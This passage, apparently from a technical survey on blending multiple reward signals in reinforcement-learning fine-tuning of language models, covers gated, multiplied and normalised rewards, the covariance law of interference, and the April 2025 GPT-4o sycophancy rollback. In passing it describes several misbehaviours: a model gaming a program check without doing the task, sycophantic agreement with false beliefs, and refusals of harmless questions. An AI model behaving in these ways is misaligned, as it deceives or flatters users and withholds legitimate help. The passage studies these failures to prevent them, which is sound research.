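The rule never adds the two scores, so no amount of helpfulness can compensate for a safety score below the threshold. However, the reward jumps sharply at the threshold. On an untagged prompt, a response with a helpfulness score of 0.9 gets a reward of 0.14 if its safety score is 0.14, and 0.9 if its safety score is 0.16. On a tagged prompt, helpfulness doesn't directly affect the reward, so a useful safe answer and a bare refusal with the same safety score get the same reward.

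A gate also depends on the accuracy of the score that controls it. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of responses that scored below 0.15 were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of all unsafe responses. Tagging prompts in advance gave some protection against the rest, because the safety score applied to responses to tagged prompts whatever its value.

More recent gates often keep the weighted sum but add conditions. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), the reward is the weighted sum multiplied by two masks, each either 0 or 1. The content mask is 0 if a response scores below 0.5 on any essential criterion, or if it only partly meets two or more of them. The format mask is 0 for faults such as repetition loops or mixed languages. Additional criteria can therefore improve a response's reward only after it has met the essential ones. The drawback is that if every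 response to a hard prompt fails the gate, all of them get zero, and the model learns nothing from the differences between them.

### Multiplied scores and penalties

Multiplication has a similar effect to a gate without the sharp jump. OpenAI used it in training GPT-5, as Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, explain. For prompts related to safety, the reward is

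r = h × s,

where h is helpfulness and s is safety, both between 0 and 1. A severe violation has s = 0 and earns nothing however helpful it is, while borderline violations have intermediate values. The helpfulness score also covers indirect help, such as a refusal that gives its reasons and suggests a safe alternative. The model can therefore earn a good reward on a request that it must not fulfil.

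The researchers compared this approach with refusal training on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users, keeping the rest of the training recipe the same. Responses were more helpful, and they were safer on dual-use requests, which have both legitimate and harmful uses. Safety was similar on plainly harmless and plainly malicious requests. But the new approach changed the supervised examples as well as the reward, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the multiplication.

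Multiplying scores still lets a high score on one objective make up for a low score on another, unless the low score is zero. A fully helpful response with a safety score of 0.5 gets the same reward as a perfectly safe one with a helpfulness score of 0.5. The scores also must not be negative, because multiplying a score of −2 by a penalty factor of 0.5 gives −1, which raises the reward instead of lowering it.

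Reflection AI used multiplied penalties to correct a side effect of Beam's tool-use training. In some of those tasks, a simulated user withheld information at the start, and the model had to ask for it. Beam then began asking needless follow-up questions and requesting clarification in ordinary conversations. The company responded by adding the two graders described earlier to the helpfulness reward:

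R = P × f(unnecessary) × f(missing) − length penalty

P is the preference score, and each f is a penalty factor that falls when its grader flags the response. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, the penalties reduced follow-up questions and requests for clarification.

A multiplied penalty takes more from a high score than from a low one. A factor of 0.7 would take 0.3 from a response with a preference score of 1, but only 0.075 from one with a score of 0.25. The penalty is therefore largest for the responses that training would otherwise reinforce most, and a poor response loses little for one more bad habit. The tool-use reward did not need a different formula, because asking questions was right in those tasks. Reflection AI had to put the correction into the reward for ordinary conversation, where the habit did harm.

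### All-or-nothing rewards

The strictest formula gives 1 if a response passes every criterion and 0 otherwise. *AdvancedIF* (2025) compares it with two alternatives for training a model to follow complex instructions. The all-or-nothing reward led to a benchmark score of 58.1, compared with 53.6 for a reward equal to the share of criteria met and 55.7 for an equal mixture of the two. *AdvancedIF* suggests that partial credit lets the model settle for meeting only some of the criteria, and that it may also add noise from errors on individual criteria. The benchmark's scoring also favours meeting every criterion, which gives the all-or-nothing reward an advantage.

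Reflection AI found that the same formula worked best for Beam on prompts that averaged about 22 criteria. When a program could check a constraint, such as a word limit, a response had to pass that check, and a judge also had to agree that it addressed the user's request. When only the program checked responses, Beam learned to pass the check without doing the task.

Requiring a response to meet every criterion makes success rare. If a model meets each of 22 criteria 90% of the time, and the criteria are independent, it meets all of them about 10% of the time. At 80% per criterion, the figure drops to 0.7%, and about 94% of groups of eight responses would contain no success. Those groups would produce no update, even if some responses came much closer than others.

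*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes a compromise called ProRubric, which divides the criteria into two to five groups. For medical triage, these correspond to ruling out emergencies, investigating the problem and deciding what the patient should do next. The reward is

R = (W₁s₁ + … + Wₖsₖ) / (W₁ + … + Wₖ),

where s is 1 only if the response meets every criterion in a group, and W is the total weight of the group's criteria. Meeting one criterion now pays only if the response also meets the others in its group.

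Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the fall in the physicians' score. It also removed the incentive to name items without discussing them. Doing so now lowered the reward by 0.3 points instead of raising it by 7.3. The full method rewrites each group as a single description and adds a failure clause, such as delaying urgent care, that voids the whole group. Recommending a needless high-risk test then lowers the reward by 5.8 points, whereas under the weighted sum it had no penalty. With the full method, Qwen3-4B scored 36.8 on the physicians' criteria and 35.0 on the ordinary lists, both better than with the weighted sum. The physicians' score was still far below the untrained model's 54.1. The full method still adds the groups' scores together, so a response can make up for failing one group by passing another.

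### Scores on different scales

Equal weights do not guarantee equal influence. GRPO learns from differences within a group of responses, so a score that varies widely has more effect than one that barely varies. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, worked out by how much. If the scores are uncorrelated and the group is large, the correlation between score i and the final advantage is

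σᵢ / √(σ₁² + … + σₙ²),

where σ is a score's standard deviation. For two scores with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98, so the update almost ignores the narrower one.

They showed the effect by training small models to translate English into Japanese, with one score for accuracy and another for readability. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct first avoided difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped using Japanese characters. In one example, it paraphrased the sentence in English and scored 0.99 for readability. Its average readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60, and a separate judge preferred its translations to the original model's only 35.6% of the time. Standardising each score within the group before adding them raised that figure to 68.8%, with small gains in both accuracy and readability.

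GDPO, which Liu and colleagues at Nvidia published in January 2026, also normalises each reward first. It then rescales the summed advantages across the batch, so that adding rewards does not make the updates larger. Liu and colleagues were mainly concerned with the information that GRPO discards. In the two-response example described earlier, GRPO gives the better response the same advantage whether it earns one reward or both, while GDPO doubles the advantage if it earns both.

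Normalisation cannot resolve a direct conflict between rewards. If three responses score 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the other, their separate advantages are nonzero but exact opposites. With equal weights they cancel, so the total is zero under both GDPO and GRPO. Liu and colleagues nevertheless use this pattern as an example of a difference that GDPO preserves and GRPO loses.

In the experiments, GDPO usually did better than GRPO. The table shows some of the results as percentages. AIME is a mathematics competition. The length limit was 4,000 tokens.

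| Model and task | Measure | Original | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, tool calls | Accuracy | 17.9 | 30.2 | 32.8 |
| | Correct format | 4.7 | 76.3 | 80.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, AIME | Accuracy | 29.8 | 23.1 | 29.4 |
| | Over the length limit | 91.5 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B, AIME | Accuracy | 55.4 | 50.2 | 53.1 |
| | Over the length limit | 85.6 | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B, AIME, brevity rewarded only if correct | Accuracy | 55.4 | 53.3 | 57.7 |
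| | Over the length limit | 85.6 | 29.2 | 12.3 |

With separate rewards for correctness and brevity, both methods made answers much shorter, but neither matched the original model's accuracy on AIME. Brevity was easier to learn than correctness. With the 1.5B model, the length reward reached its maximum within about 100 steps, while correctness fell at first. Reducing the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 made little difference to how often the 7B model exceeded the length limit, and only a weight of 0.25 clearly relaxed the constraint.

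Gating the length reward, so that the model earned it only for correct answers, worked better than reweighting it. With the gate, the 7B model's accuracy under GDPO rose to 57.7%, above the original model's, but more of its answers were overlong. Gating also made the effect of changing the weight more predictable. GDPO helped with three rewards too. On one set of programming problems, it matched GRPO's pass rate of 65.6% while reducing the share of overlong answers from 19.3% to 15.8% and the share of programs with bugs from 3.9% to 2.5%.

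Liu and colleagues also tried leaving out the division by the standard deviation. On tool calls, accuracy was 29.3%, close to that of ordinary GRPO, but the model never produced the correct format. The correctness reward ran from −3 to 3 and the format reward from 0 to 1, so differences in correctness may have outweighed differences in format.

Normalising every score can also enlarge noise, because it can mean dividing by a small standard deviation. Suppose seven of eight responses score 0.90 for tone and the eighth scores 0.91. After normalisation, the eighth has an advantage of about 2.6, the same as if it had scored 1 and the others 0. *RAGEN-2* (2026) shows more generally that under GRPO, the minimum noise in the update is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards.

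Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, found a related problem in judges, whose scores rise more when a response meets some criteria than when it meets others. They used correct labels to rescale the scores so that the average rise was the same for every criterion. With Mistral-7B as the judge, this reduced the share of groups that the combined score ranked entirely correctly from 75.3% to 70.3%, partly because rescaling a weakly detected criterion also magnifies the judge's errors on it. Their alternative leaves the imbalance in place and limits how far any one criterion can separate two responses.

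*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons, reports four failed variants of GDPO. None did better than a single reward that counted secondary terms only when the answer was correct. One variant was unstable and another ran out of memory, so these runs are much weaker evidence than a controlled comparison. Like the AIME results, though, they suggest that a gate is useful when one objective matters most.

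Another option is to keep the total reward and change only the number GRPO divides it by. *CorrGRPO* (2026) gives an example in which one of three rewards accounts for 91% of the variance of the total, and so largely determines the size of every update. The method replaces the covariances in the denominator with correlations, which do not depend on scale. This is a narrower correction than GDPO's because the large reward still dominates the total.

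### Choosing the weights

Developers often choose weights by hand. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Safe and Aligned Language Generation*, gave equal weight to politeness, meaningfulness, actionability and safety. Their smallest model improved on all four, and its safety score rose from 0.42 to 0.70. However, the same reward model supplied both the training reward and the final scores. They planned to increase the weight on safety if the model failed a check on sensitive prompts, but it passed.

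A developer can instead search for the weights that do best on a benchmark, or train a small network to set them for each prompt. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *ENCORE* that a search risks overfitting the weights to the benchmark, and that a network needs more data and makes the weights harder to interpret. They based each safety rule's weight on the entropy of its ratings, which is high when a judge spreads its ratings evenly across the scale and low when they cluster. When a language model rated about 70,000 pairs of responses on ten rules, the ratings for rules with higher entropy tended to agree less often with human preferences (a correlation of −0.93).

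The weight of rule k, with entropy Hₖ, is

wₖ = exp(−Hₖ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(−Hⱼ/τ).

The default value of τ is 2, and a larger value makes the weights more equal. Two rules with entropies of 1 and 2 would get weights of 0.62 and 0.38. On the safety tasks in RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, weighting rules by entropy outperformed uniform and random weights without further training.

A rule that gives every response the same rating has zero entropy and would receive the largest weight, even though it could not distinguish good responses from bad ones. The method also measures how reliable a rule is, not how much a developer cares about it. A rule against a rare but serious harm might deserve a large weight even if the judge applies it inconsistently.

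Weights can also change during training. In Zhi, Zhou and colleagues' *SPARD* (2026), objectives that are improving steadily gain weight and those that have stalled lose it. Let Q be the recent rise in an objective's average score, after a small deduction for variability. The update is

new weight ∝ old weight × exp(ηQ),

followed by rescaling so that the weights add up to 1. With η = 3, as in the experiments, two objectives that start with equal weights would move to 57% and 43% if one had Q = 0.1 and the other Q = 0.

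The researchers used eight criteria, including correctness, instruction following and fluency. Averaged over seven benchmarks, SPARD raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 48.5 to 50.0 and Qwen3-8B's from 62.2 to 63.7, compared with fixed equal weights. SPARD also changes how much each type of prompt counts, so the gain does not come from the reward weights alone. Weighting objectives by their progress is questionable for safety, because an objective can stall at an unacceptable level and then lose weight. Constrained optimisation, covered later, raises the weight of any objective that falls below a required level.

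### What attribute scores add to a preference score

A developer could avoid all these choices by asking a judge for one overall score instead of separate ones. The evidence on which is better is mixed. In the experiments by Zhi and colleagues, asking a judge for one score based on all eight criteria produced worse averages than adding eight separate scores, 45.6 against 48.5 for Qwen2.5-7B and 61.7 against 62.2 for Qwen3-8B. But in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, having the judge assess the whole checklist at once recovered nearly 40% of the fall in the physicians' score, slightly more than grouping the original criteria did. An overall judgement can account for how criteria depend on each other, which a sum cannot, but it gives the developer no weights to adjust.

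Attribute scores can also make a preference model harder to exploit. In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested reward models on prompts unlike those in their training data. They used each reward model to train a policy or to select the best of many responses, then measured quality with a stronger reward model. The earlier methods they compared failed in at least one of these two uses, with quality falling as training or selection pushed the reward higher. Averaging a preference score with scores for attributes such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity gave steadier gains, since a response then had to do well in several ways.

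Attribute models often score responses less accurately than preference models because ratings on several attributes are harder to collect than choices between two responses. When Zhang and colleagues trained the two kinds of model separately and averaged their outputs, the combination did worse than a plain preference model at selecting the best of many responses.

They then trained one reward model with two outputs, a preference score and a set of attribute scores, that shared the same internal representation. Preference data improved the attribute scores, and attribute data made the preference score more robust. Using the preference score alone worked about as well as averaging both outputs. Separate attribute labels can therefore help train the reward model, even if the language model receives only one preference score.

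## Why a blended reward can raise one property and lower another

Training on a blended reward raises the total but does not guarantee that every objective in it will rise. In a case of interference, an objective falls even though it has a positive weight and its judge makes no mistakes.

Suppose the model in the garlic example gives each of the four replies 25% of the time, and one small update then shifts these probabilities according to the sum of the three scores.

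| Response | Sum | Probability after the update | Factuality | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm agreement that garlic is working | 1.0 | 23.25% | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Blunt correction, with an order to see a doctor today | 1.8 | 25.25% | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| Sympathetic refusal to discuss the treatment | 1.6 | 24.75% | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Correction that acknowledges the fear and urges care today | 2.4 | 26.75% | 0.9 | 0.6 |

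Average factuality rises from 0.525 to 0.542, while average tone falls from 0.500 to 0.492. The warmest reply has the lowest sum, so it becomes rarer, which lowers average tone by more than the gentle correction raises it. Here the fall in tone is welcome, because the warmest reply is false. The same arithmetic can also lower factuality.

### The covariance law

In *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (February 2026), Lu and Jiang derived a rule for predicting which objectives an update will raise. They begin with an idealised update that increases the blended score, subject to a penalty for moving away from the current model. It multiplies the probability of each response by e^(ηs), where s is the response's blended score and η is the step size, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

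For a small step, this is almost the same as multiplying each probability by 1 + η(s − s̄), where s̄ is the average blended score for the prompt. The table above used this factor with η = 0.1. To find the new average of one objective's score r, multiply each response's r by its new probability and add up the results. The 1 in the factor gives back the old average, so the change is η times the average of r(s − s̄). That average is the covariance between r and s:

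change in the objective ≈ η · Cov(r, s).

The covariance is positive if responses with high blended scores also tend to score well on the objective, and negative if they tend to score badly. In the garlic example, tone has a covariance of −0.08 with the sum, so a step of 0.1 lowers average tone by 0.008. Over many prompts, the change depends on the average of the covariances within each prompt. Lu and Jiang also extended the result to GRPO, which limits the size of each update. The extension holds if the limit does not remove too much of the update.

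If the blended score is a weighted sum of factuality and tone, the covariance for factuality splits into two parts:

Cov(factuality, blend) = w · Var(factuality) + (1 − w) · Cov(factuality, tone),

where w is the weight on factuality and 1 − w the weight on tone. The first part is never negative, because a variance cannot be. The second is negative whenever warmer responses tend to be less accurate.

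Suppose that on prompts where users hold false beliefs, factuality has a variance of 0.04 and a covariance with tone of −0.06. With equal weights, the factuality term is 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.02 and the tone term is 0.5 × −0.06 = −0.03, so the total is −0.01 and factuality falls. If w is the weight on factuality and 1 − w is the weight on tone, factuality rises only if 0.04w is greater than 0.06(1 − w), which requires w to be above 0.6. The table also shows what happens to tone if its variance is 0.16.

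| Weight on factuality | Covariance of factuality with the blend | Covariance of tone with the blend |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −0.010 | 0.050 |
| 0.60 | 0.000 | 0.028 |
| 0.67 | 0.007 | 0.013 |
| 0.75 | 0.015 | −0.005 |

Both objectives rise if the weight on factuality is between 0.60 and about 0.73. With two objectives, such a range always exists unless the scores are perfectly opposed. Standardising both scores before adding them, as GDPO does, gives a weight within that range. The standard deviations here are 0.2 for factuality and 0.4 for tone, so dividing by them doubles the relative weight of factuality, which is equivalent to a factuality weight of 0.67.

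With three objectives, standardising the scores does not guarantee that none of the properties will fall. If factuality has a correlation of −0.65 with both tone and brevity, the sum of the three standardised scores has a covariance with factuality proportional to 1 − 0.65 − 0.65 = −0.3. Factuality then falls, although neither conflict alone would lower it.

Fixed weights can also stop raising both objectives partway through training, because the covariances depend on the responses that the model currently produces. Suppose training halves the standard deviation of factuality while its correlation with tone stays the same. The variance of factuality shrinks by three quarters, to 0.01, but its covariance with tone shrinks only by half, to −0.03. Factuality now rises only if its weight is above 0.75, so a weight of 0.67, which used to raise both objectives, lowers it. A blended reward can therefore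 easily lower an objective on which most responses already score alike.

### Nine ways of combining rewards

Lu and Jiang tested nine existing algorithms for training on several objectives. Five of them combine the rewards, including a plain sum with equal weights, and four combine the updates that each objective would produce. The main experiments used MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, with three rewards of 0 or 1:

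- Accuracy is 1 if the final answer matches the reference.
- Clarity is 1 if the response marks its final answer and shows step-by-step structure, such as two numbered items or two words like "first" and "then".
- Conciseness is 1 if the response is shorter than the average of all responses in training so far.

Lu and Jiang counted a run as showing interference if one objective fell from its peak by more than noise and more than 15% of its range while another improved. Of 30 runs on three small models, 19 showed interference, and accuracy was the objective that fell in all 19. The 30 runs include a tenth algorithm, COVER, which is their own remedy and is discussed in the next section. Switching to GRPO gave a similar count, 21 of 30.

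Reinforcement learning can be unstable even with one objective, so Lu and Jiang also trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base on each reward alone. The table shows results averaged over three runs. The fall is the highest accuracy during training minus the final accuracy, in percentage points.

| Reward | Final accuracy (%) | Fall from peak | Clarity (%) | Length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 2.0 | – | 3.0 | 989 |
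| Accuracy | 53.5 | 5.9 | 89.3 | 505 |
| Clarity | 13.4 | 34.9 | 94.8 | 1,020 |
| Conciseness | 0.0 | 15.3 | 0.0 | 2 |
| All three, equal weights | 35.9 | 14.1 | 99.2 | 113 |

Accuracy ended almost 18 points lower with the blended reward than with training on accuracy alone, and it fell more than twice as far from its peak. The other two objectives therefore caused most of the fall. Accuracy still ended far above the original model's, so a developer who compared only the start and end of the run would not see the interference.

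Training on either accuracy or clarity initially improved the other. Training on accuracy alone raised clarity to 89.3%, and training on clarity alone took accuracy above 40% before it collapsed. The conciseness reward is more likely to explain the lower accuracy under the blended reward. It compares each response's length with the average so far, so as responses get shorter, later ones must be shorter still to score well. With conciseness as the only reward, the model ended up writing two tokens. With all three rewards, it wrote 113, which leaves little room to work through a competition problem.

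The same thing happened on other tasks. When Lu and Jiang rewarded a small model for programs that were correct and short, the average program shrank from 73 tokens to 19, and the share of programs that passed their tests fell from 56.5% to 42.4%. In a summarisation task, summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about 4. Their content overlap with a reference summary fell from 0.241 to 0.054, while the score for leaving out anything not in the reference rose. On easier, grade-school mathematics problems, however, both accuracy and clarity rose.

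These rewards are simple rules, chosen to avoid errors from judges, and none of them measures tone or factuality. One experiment included a harmlessness score, but it started at 0.999 and could hardly improve. The score came from a classifier that detects toxic language, which would not have flagged a polite answer to a dangerous request. The evidence that blending causes interference is therefore much stronger for accuracy and length than for the objectives that make the garlic prompt difficult.

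The experiments also confirm the covariance law only in part. In a test of instruction following, one reward counted words, up to a limit of 150, as a stand-in for helpfulness. Its covariance with the blended score was negative on 42% of prompts, by far the highest share of the three objectives, and the reward ended slightly below its starting value, which is consistent with the law. On MATH-500, fewer than 1% of prompts had negative covariances, yet accuracy still fell from its peak.

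Lu and Jiang's explanation is that the law describes only a single update. This seems incomplete, because an objective that rises at every update cannot fall over the whole run. The real updates must have differed from the idealised one, which changes the probability of each response separately. A language model cannot do that because its parameters are shared. Learning to shorten its answer to an easy problem probably also shortens its answers to hard ones. A positive covariance therefore suggests that an objective will rise but does not guarantee it.

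### Why some models showed interference and others did not

Eighteen of the 19 runs with interference were on the two Qwen2.5 models. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, only the plain weighted sum caused interference. Seven of the other eight existing algorithms raised accuracy, clarity and conciseness together, and the eighth failed to learn.

Model size does not explain the difference. Lu and Jiang trained five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems, and Qwen3-8B-Base was again the exception. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 31% to 80%, while Qwen2.5-7B-Base fell from an early peak of 67% to 51%. Initial ability does not explain the difference either, since Ministral-8B began a similar test at 74% and ended at 51%.

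Lu and Jiang's own explanation is a set of mathematical conditions under which training on the blended reward converges on the best response instead of stalling at one that satisfies only the easy objectives. Stalling is more likely if the model gives the best response a very low probability, if that response has a low blended score, or if the updates from its different tokens cancel out. So a model that starts in a better position can succeed where another stalls, even with the same rewards and algorithm. The explanation remains untested, because Lu and Jiang did not measure these quantities in the Qwen models. Doing so takes too much computation for a modern language model.

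The response lengths suggest a simpler explanation, which is that accuracy may hold up where answers stay long enough to contain the reasoning. Qwen3-8B-Base's answers shrank from about 1,900 tokens to 650, while those of the other four large models shrank to about 100. The one algorithm that caused interference on Qwen3-1.7B-Base also shortened its answers to about 210 tokens, and accuracy fell by 20 points. On Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, the two most accurate of the nine algorithms gave answers several times as long as those of COVER, which was close behind in accuracy. This doesn't explain why Qwen3's answers stayed longer despite the pressure to be brief.

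### How strongly objectives conflict in practice

Under the covariance law, the outcome depends on how the scores are related, which a developer can measure before training. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) measured this relationship for several pairs of objectives. Their method, MAESTRO, trains a single model to follow weights written in the prompt, such as "80% harmless, 20% helpful", and concentrates training on the weightings where the model currently performs worst.

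They took responses from a model that had been through SFT but not trained for either objective, and checked how often two reward models put a pair of responses in the same order. Unrelated scores would give the same order 50% of the time. The table also gives the rank correlation, which runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. The last column uses the covariance law to calculate, from these correlations, the weights on either objective for which both would rise. This calculation treats the rank correlation as an ordinary correlation and assumes that both scores have the same spread.

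| Objectives | Prompts | Agreement (%) | Rank correlation | Weights for which both rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless and helpful | BeaverTails | 26.1 | −0.657 | 40–60% |
| Harmless and helpful | HH-RLHF | 26.0 | −0.652 | 39–61% |
| Humorous and helpful | BeaverTails | 35.6 | −0.431 | 30–70% |
| Humorous and helpful | HH-RLHF | 38.3 | −0.351 | 26–74% |
| Good summary and faithful to the source | Reddit posts | 43.6 | −0.191 | 16–84% |

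The reward models for harmlessness and helpfulness disagreed on about three pairs in four. If a developer gave harmlessness 70% of the weight, helpfulness would not rise along with it. Even with equal weights, each objective would improve only about a third as fast as it would if the two were unrelated.

Summary quality and faithfulness conflict much less, and when objectives hardly conflict, the choice of weights matters little. In a variant of that task with a different reward model for summary quality, the rank correlation was −0.185, and MAESTRO gave nearly identical responses whatever weights the prompt specified. Training a separate model for each weighting made only a slight difference.

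Some of the conflict between harmlessness and helpfulness comes from the reward models that score the responses. After training on HH-RLHF, which mixes ordinary and harmful requests, models asked to prioritize harmlessness refused questions such as "What are some of the health benefits of yogurt?" The harmlessness reward model used in training gave these refusals high scores, but a second one that Lee and colleagues had kept out of training gave them low scores. Training the reward model on better data could remove this part of the conflict, much as OpenAI reduced over-refusal by correcting its safety labels.

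The correlation was just as negative on BeaverTails, a dataset of harmful requests that a model should often refuse. That conflict is harder to remove because the helpfulness score rewards thorough answers and the harmlessness score rewards withholding them. Changing the definition of helpfulness might reduce the conflict. For example, OpenAI's reward for GPT-5 gives credit for refusals that give a reason and suggest a safe alternative.

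The figures are also only a rough guide because the covariance law concerns different responses to the same prompt, whereas correlations over a whole test set can also reflect differences between prompts. The figures come from a single model before reinforcement learning, and these correlations may change once training begins.

### Predicting which behaviours will grow

The same reasoning applies to a behaviour that no reward measures, such as adding a needless list or agreeing with a false claim. One can score each response 1 if it shows the behaviour and 0 if it does not. The covariance law then predicts whether the behaviour will become more common.

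Reflection AI's growth equation for Beam, introduced earlier, is a version of this calculation. Suppose a share π of the responses in a group show a behaviour and score g standard deviations above the rest. Advantages average zero within a group, so the responses with the behaviour have an average advantage of (1 − π)g, and the others have −πg. The equation assumes that each kind of response gains weight in proportion to its share multiplied by its average advantage. If κη is the speed of learning, the weight changes at a rate of κη · π(1 − π)g for responses with the behaviour and −κη · π(1 − π)g for the others. The difference between these two rates, 2κη · g · π(1 − π), is the equation's rate of change in the log-odds.

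The quantity π(1 − π)g equals the covariance between the behaviour and the advantage, so the equation gives the same direction of change as Lu and Jiang's law, but a different speed. In their idealised update, the log-odds of a behaviour rise at a rate that depends only on the reward gap, however rare the behaviour is. In Beam's equation, a behaviour found in 1% of responses gains log-odds about 25 times more slowly than one found in half of them. A bad habit can therefore go almost unnoticed for much of a run and then spread quickly.

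Reflection AI developed the equation because counting behaviours after SFT was not enough. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, the SFT model already showed most of the behaviours that mattered for alignment, but reinforcement learning could greatly change how common they were.

The companion equation says that a reward rises at a rate of κη times the standard deviation of the scores within a group. When the company tested it on 318 runs, its predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains. A simpler predictor, the best result the model could reach with several attempts at each prompt, had a correlation of only 0.46. The spread of scores therefore contains information about the gains that this best result does not. The company also found that the growth equation predicted which misbehaviours would grow and which would shrink under different reward functions. This evidence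 is less extensive than the 318 runs, but more relevant to a developer choosing a blend.

A developer can use the equation to test new weights without training a model, by recalculating the total scores of responses already collected. In the garlic example, suppose the tone score counts t times as much as factuality or safety. Warm agreement then scores t, and the other three replies average 1.6 + t/3. Once t exceeds 2.4, warm agreement scores above that average, and training begins to make this false reply more likely. The gentle correction still has the highest score at that point, so a developer who checked only which response ranks first would miss the change.

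Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived a similar condition for sycophancy, which they define as agreement with a user's false belief. Under mild optimisation, sycophancy increases if agreeing responses have a higher average reward than correcting ones. The size of the increase also depends on how evenly the model's initial responses are split between agreeing and correcting. If the model corrects the user almost every time, there are few agreeing responses to reinforce. Such reward gaps were common in their experiments and shifted behaviour in every configuration tested.

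Under strong optimisation, a behaviour can become more common even if its average reward is lower. Suppose that correcting responses always get a reward of 1, while agreeing responses get 0 nine times out of ten and 5 the tenth time. Correcting responses have the higher average, 1 against 0.5. Optimisation multiplies the original model's probability of each response by e^(βr), where r is the response's reward and a larger β means a weaker penalty for drifting from the original model. At β = 0.1, the average multiplier is 1.11 for correcting responses and 1.06 for agreeing ones, so sycophancy falls. At β = 1, the multipliers are 2.7 and 15.7, and sycophancy rises sharply because the few agreeing responses with a reward of 5 account for most of the second average.

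Shapira and colleagues trace the problem to the preference data, because optimisation can amplify a bias in the reward but does not create one. If the people who compare responses tend to favour those that agree with the user, the reward model learns to give those responses higher scores.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A well-known case of a blended reward going wrong is an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT. OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The company acknowledged that this raised safety concerns, including about mental health and emotional over-reliance on the model.

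OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since its launch in May 2024. For each update, the company tested many small changes to the training process separately, then combined them in a single model. The reinforcement learning stage used several reward signals at once, covering whether answers were correct, helpful and safe, whether they followed the company's written rules for model behaviour, and whether users liked them. OpenAI noted that the choice of signals and their relative weights both shape the model's behaviour.

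The April update changed how the model used feedback from users, memory of past conversations and more recent data, among other things. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal was useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Memory also made sycophancy worse in some cases, although the company had no evidence of a broad effect.

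Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but the covariance law shows how such changes can have a bad effect together, even if their effects simply add up. Suppose that correcting false beliefs starts with a covariance of 0.05 with the total reward, and that each of three changes lowers it by 0.02. Any one change leaves the covariance at 0.03, so corrections still become more common, but all three bring it to −0.01, so corrections become rarer. These numbers are illustrative, because OpenAI published neither its weights nor its scores.

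OpenAI's checks before release did not catch the problem. The model did well on standard evaluations, and a small group of users who tried it in an A/B test against the existing version seemed to like it. That test relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, so it was likely to share the new reward's bias. None of the evaluations required before release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, since some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI weighed their doubts against the positive results from users and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

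By Sunday, 27 April, it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday, it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. It also promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as reasons to block a launch.

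Meta's experience with a similar signal suggests that cleaning the data may not be enough. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model trained on a million examples to predict whether users of the Meta AI chatbot would give a response a "Love" reaction. The researchers combined it with separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. The Love model was biased against safety, and removing unsafe examples with a safety classifier reduced the bias only marginally. This bias concerned safety rather than sycophancy, but in both cases a signal of what users liked conflicted with another objective.

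The GPT-4o incident is good evidence that changes can pass their tests separately but fail in combination, and that adding a useful signal to a blend can do harm by weakening the influence of the others. It is weaker evidence about the exact cause, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish a comparison in which it removed one change at a time. The thumbs-up signal may have caused most of the harm or only some of it.

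The incident also does not show that OpenAI should have trained on its objectives separately. A model trained only on user feedback might well have become more sycophantic, because no other reward would have restrained it. According to OpenAI, the earlier blend had kept sycophancy under control, and the problem began when the balance of rewards changed.

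## Resolving conflicts while training on all objectives at once

A developer can try to reduce interference between objectives without splitting the training run. They can change the weight on each objective during training, have the algorithm edit the updates from different objectives, or favour training examples on which the objectives agree. Each method also determines, explicitly or by default, which objective gives way in a conflict.

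### A limit on harm

To set a fixed weight, developers must decide how much helpfulness is worth a given amount of safety. Many would find it easier to decide how much harm they will accept. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) turned such a limit into a training method. Annotators marked each response as safe or unsafe against 14 categories of harm, then ranked the responses to each prompt separately for helpfulness and for harmlessness. The researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on both the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels, so that a positive cost means a harmful response and a negative cost a harmless one.

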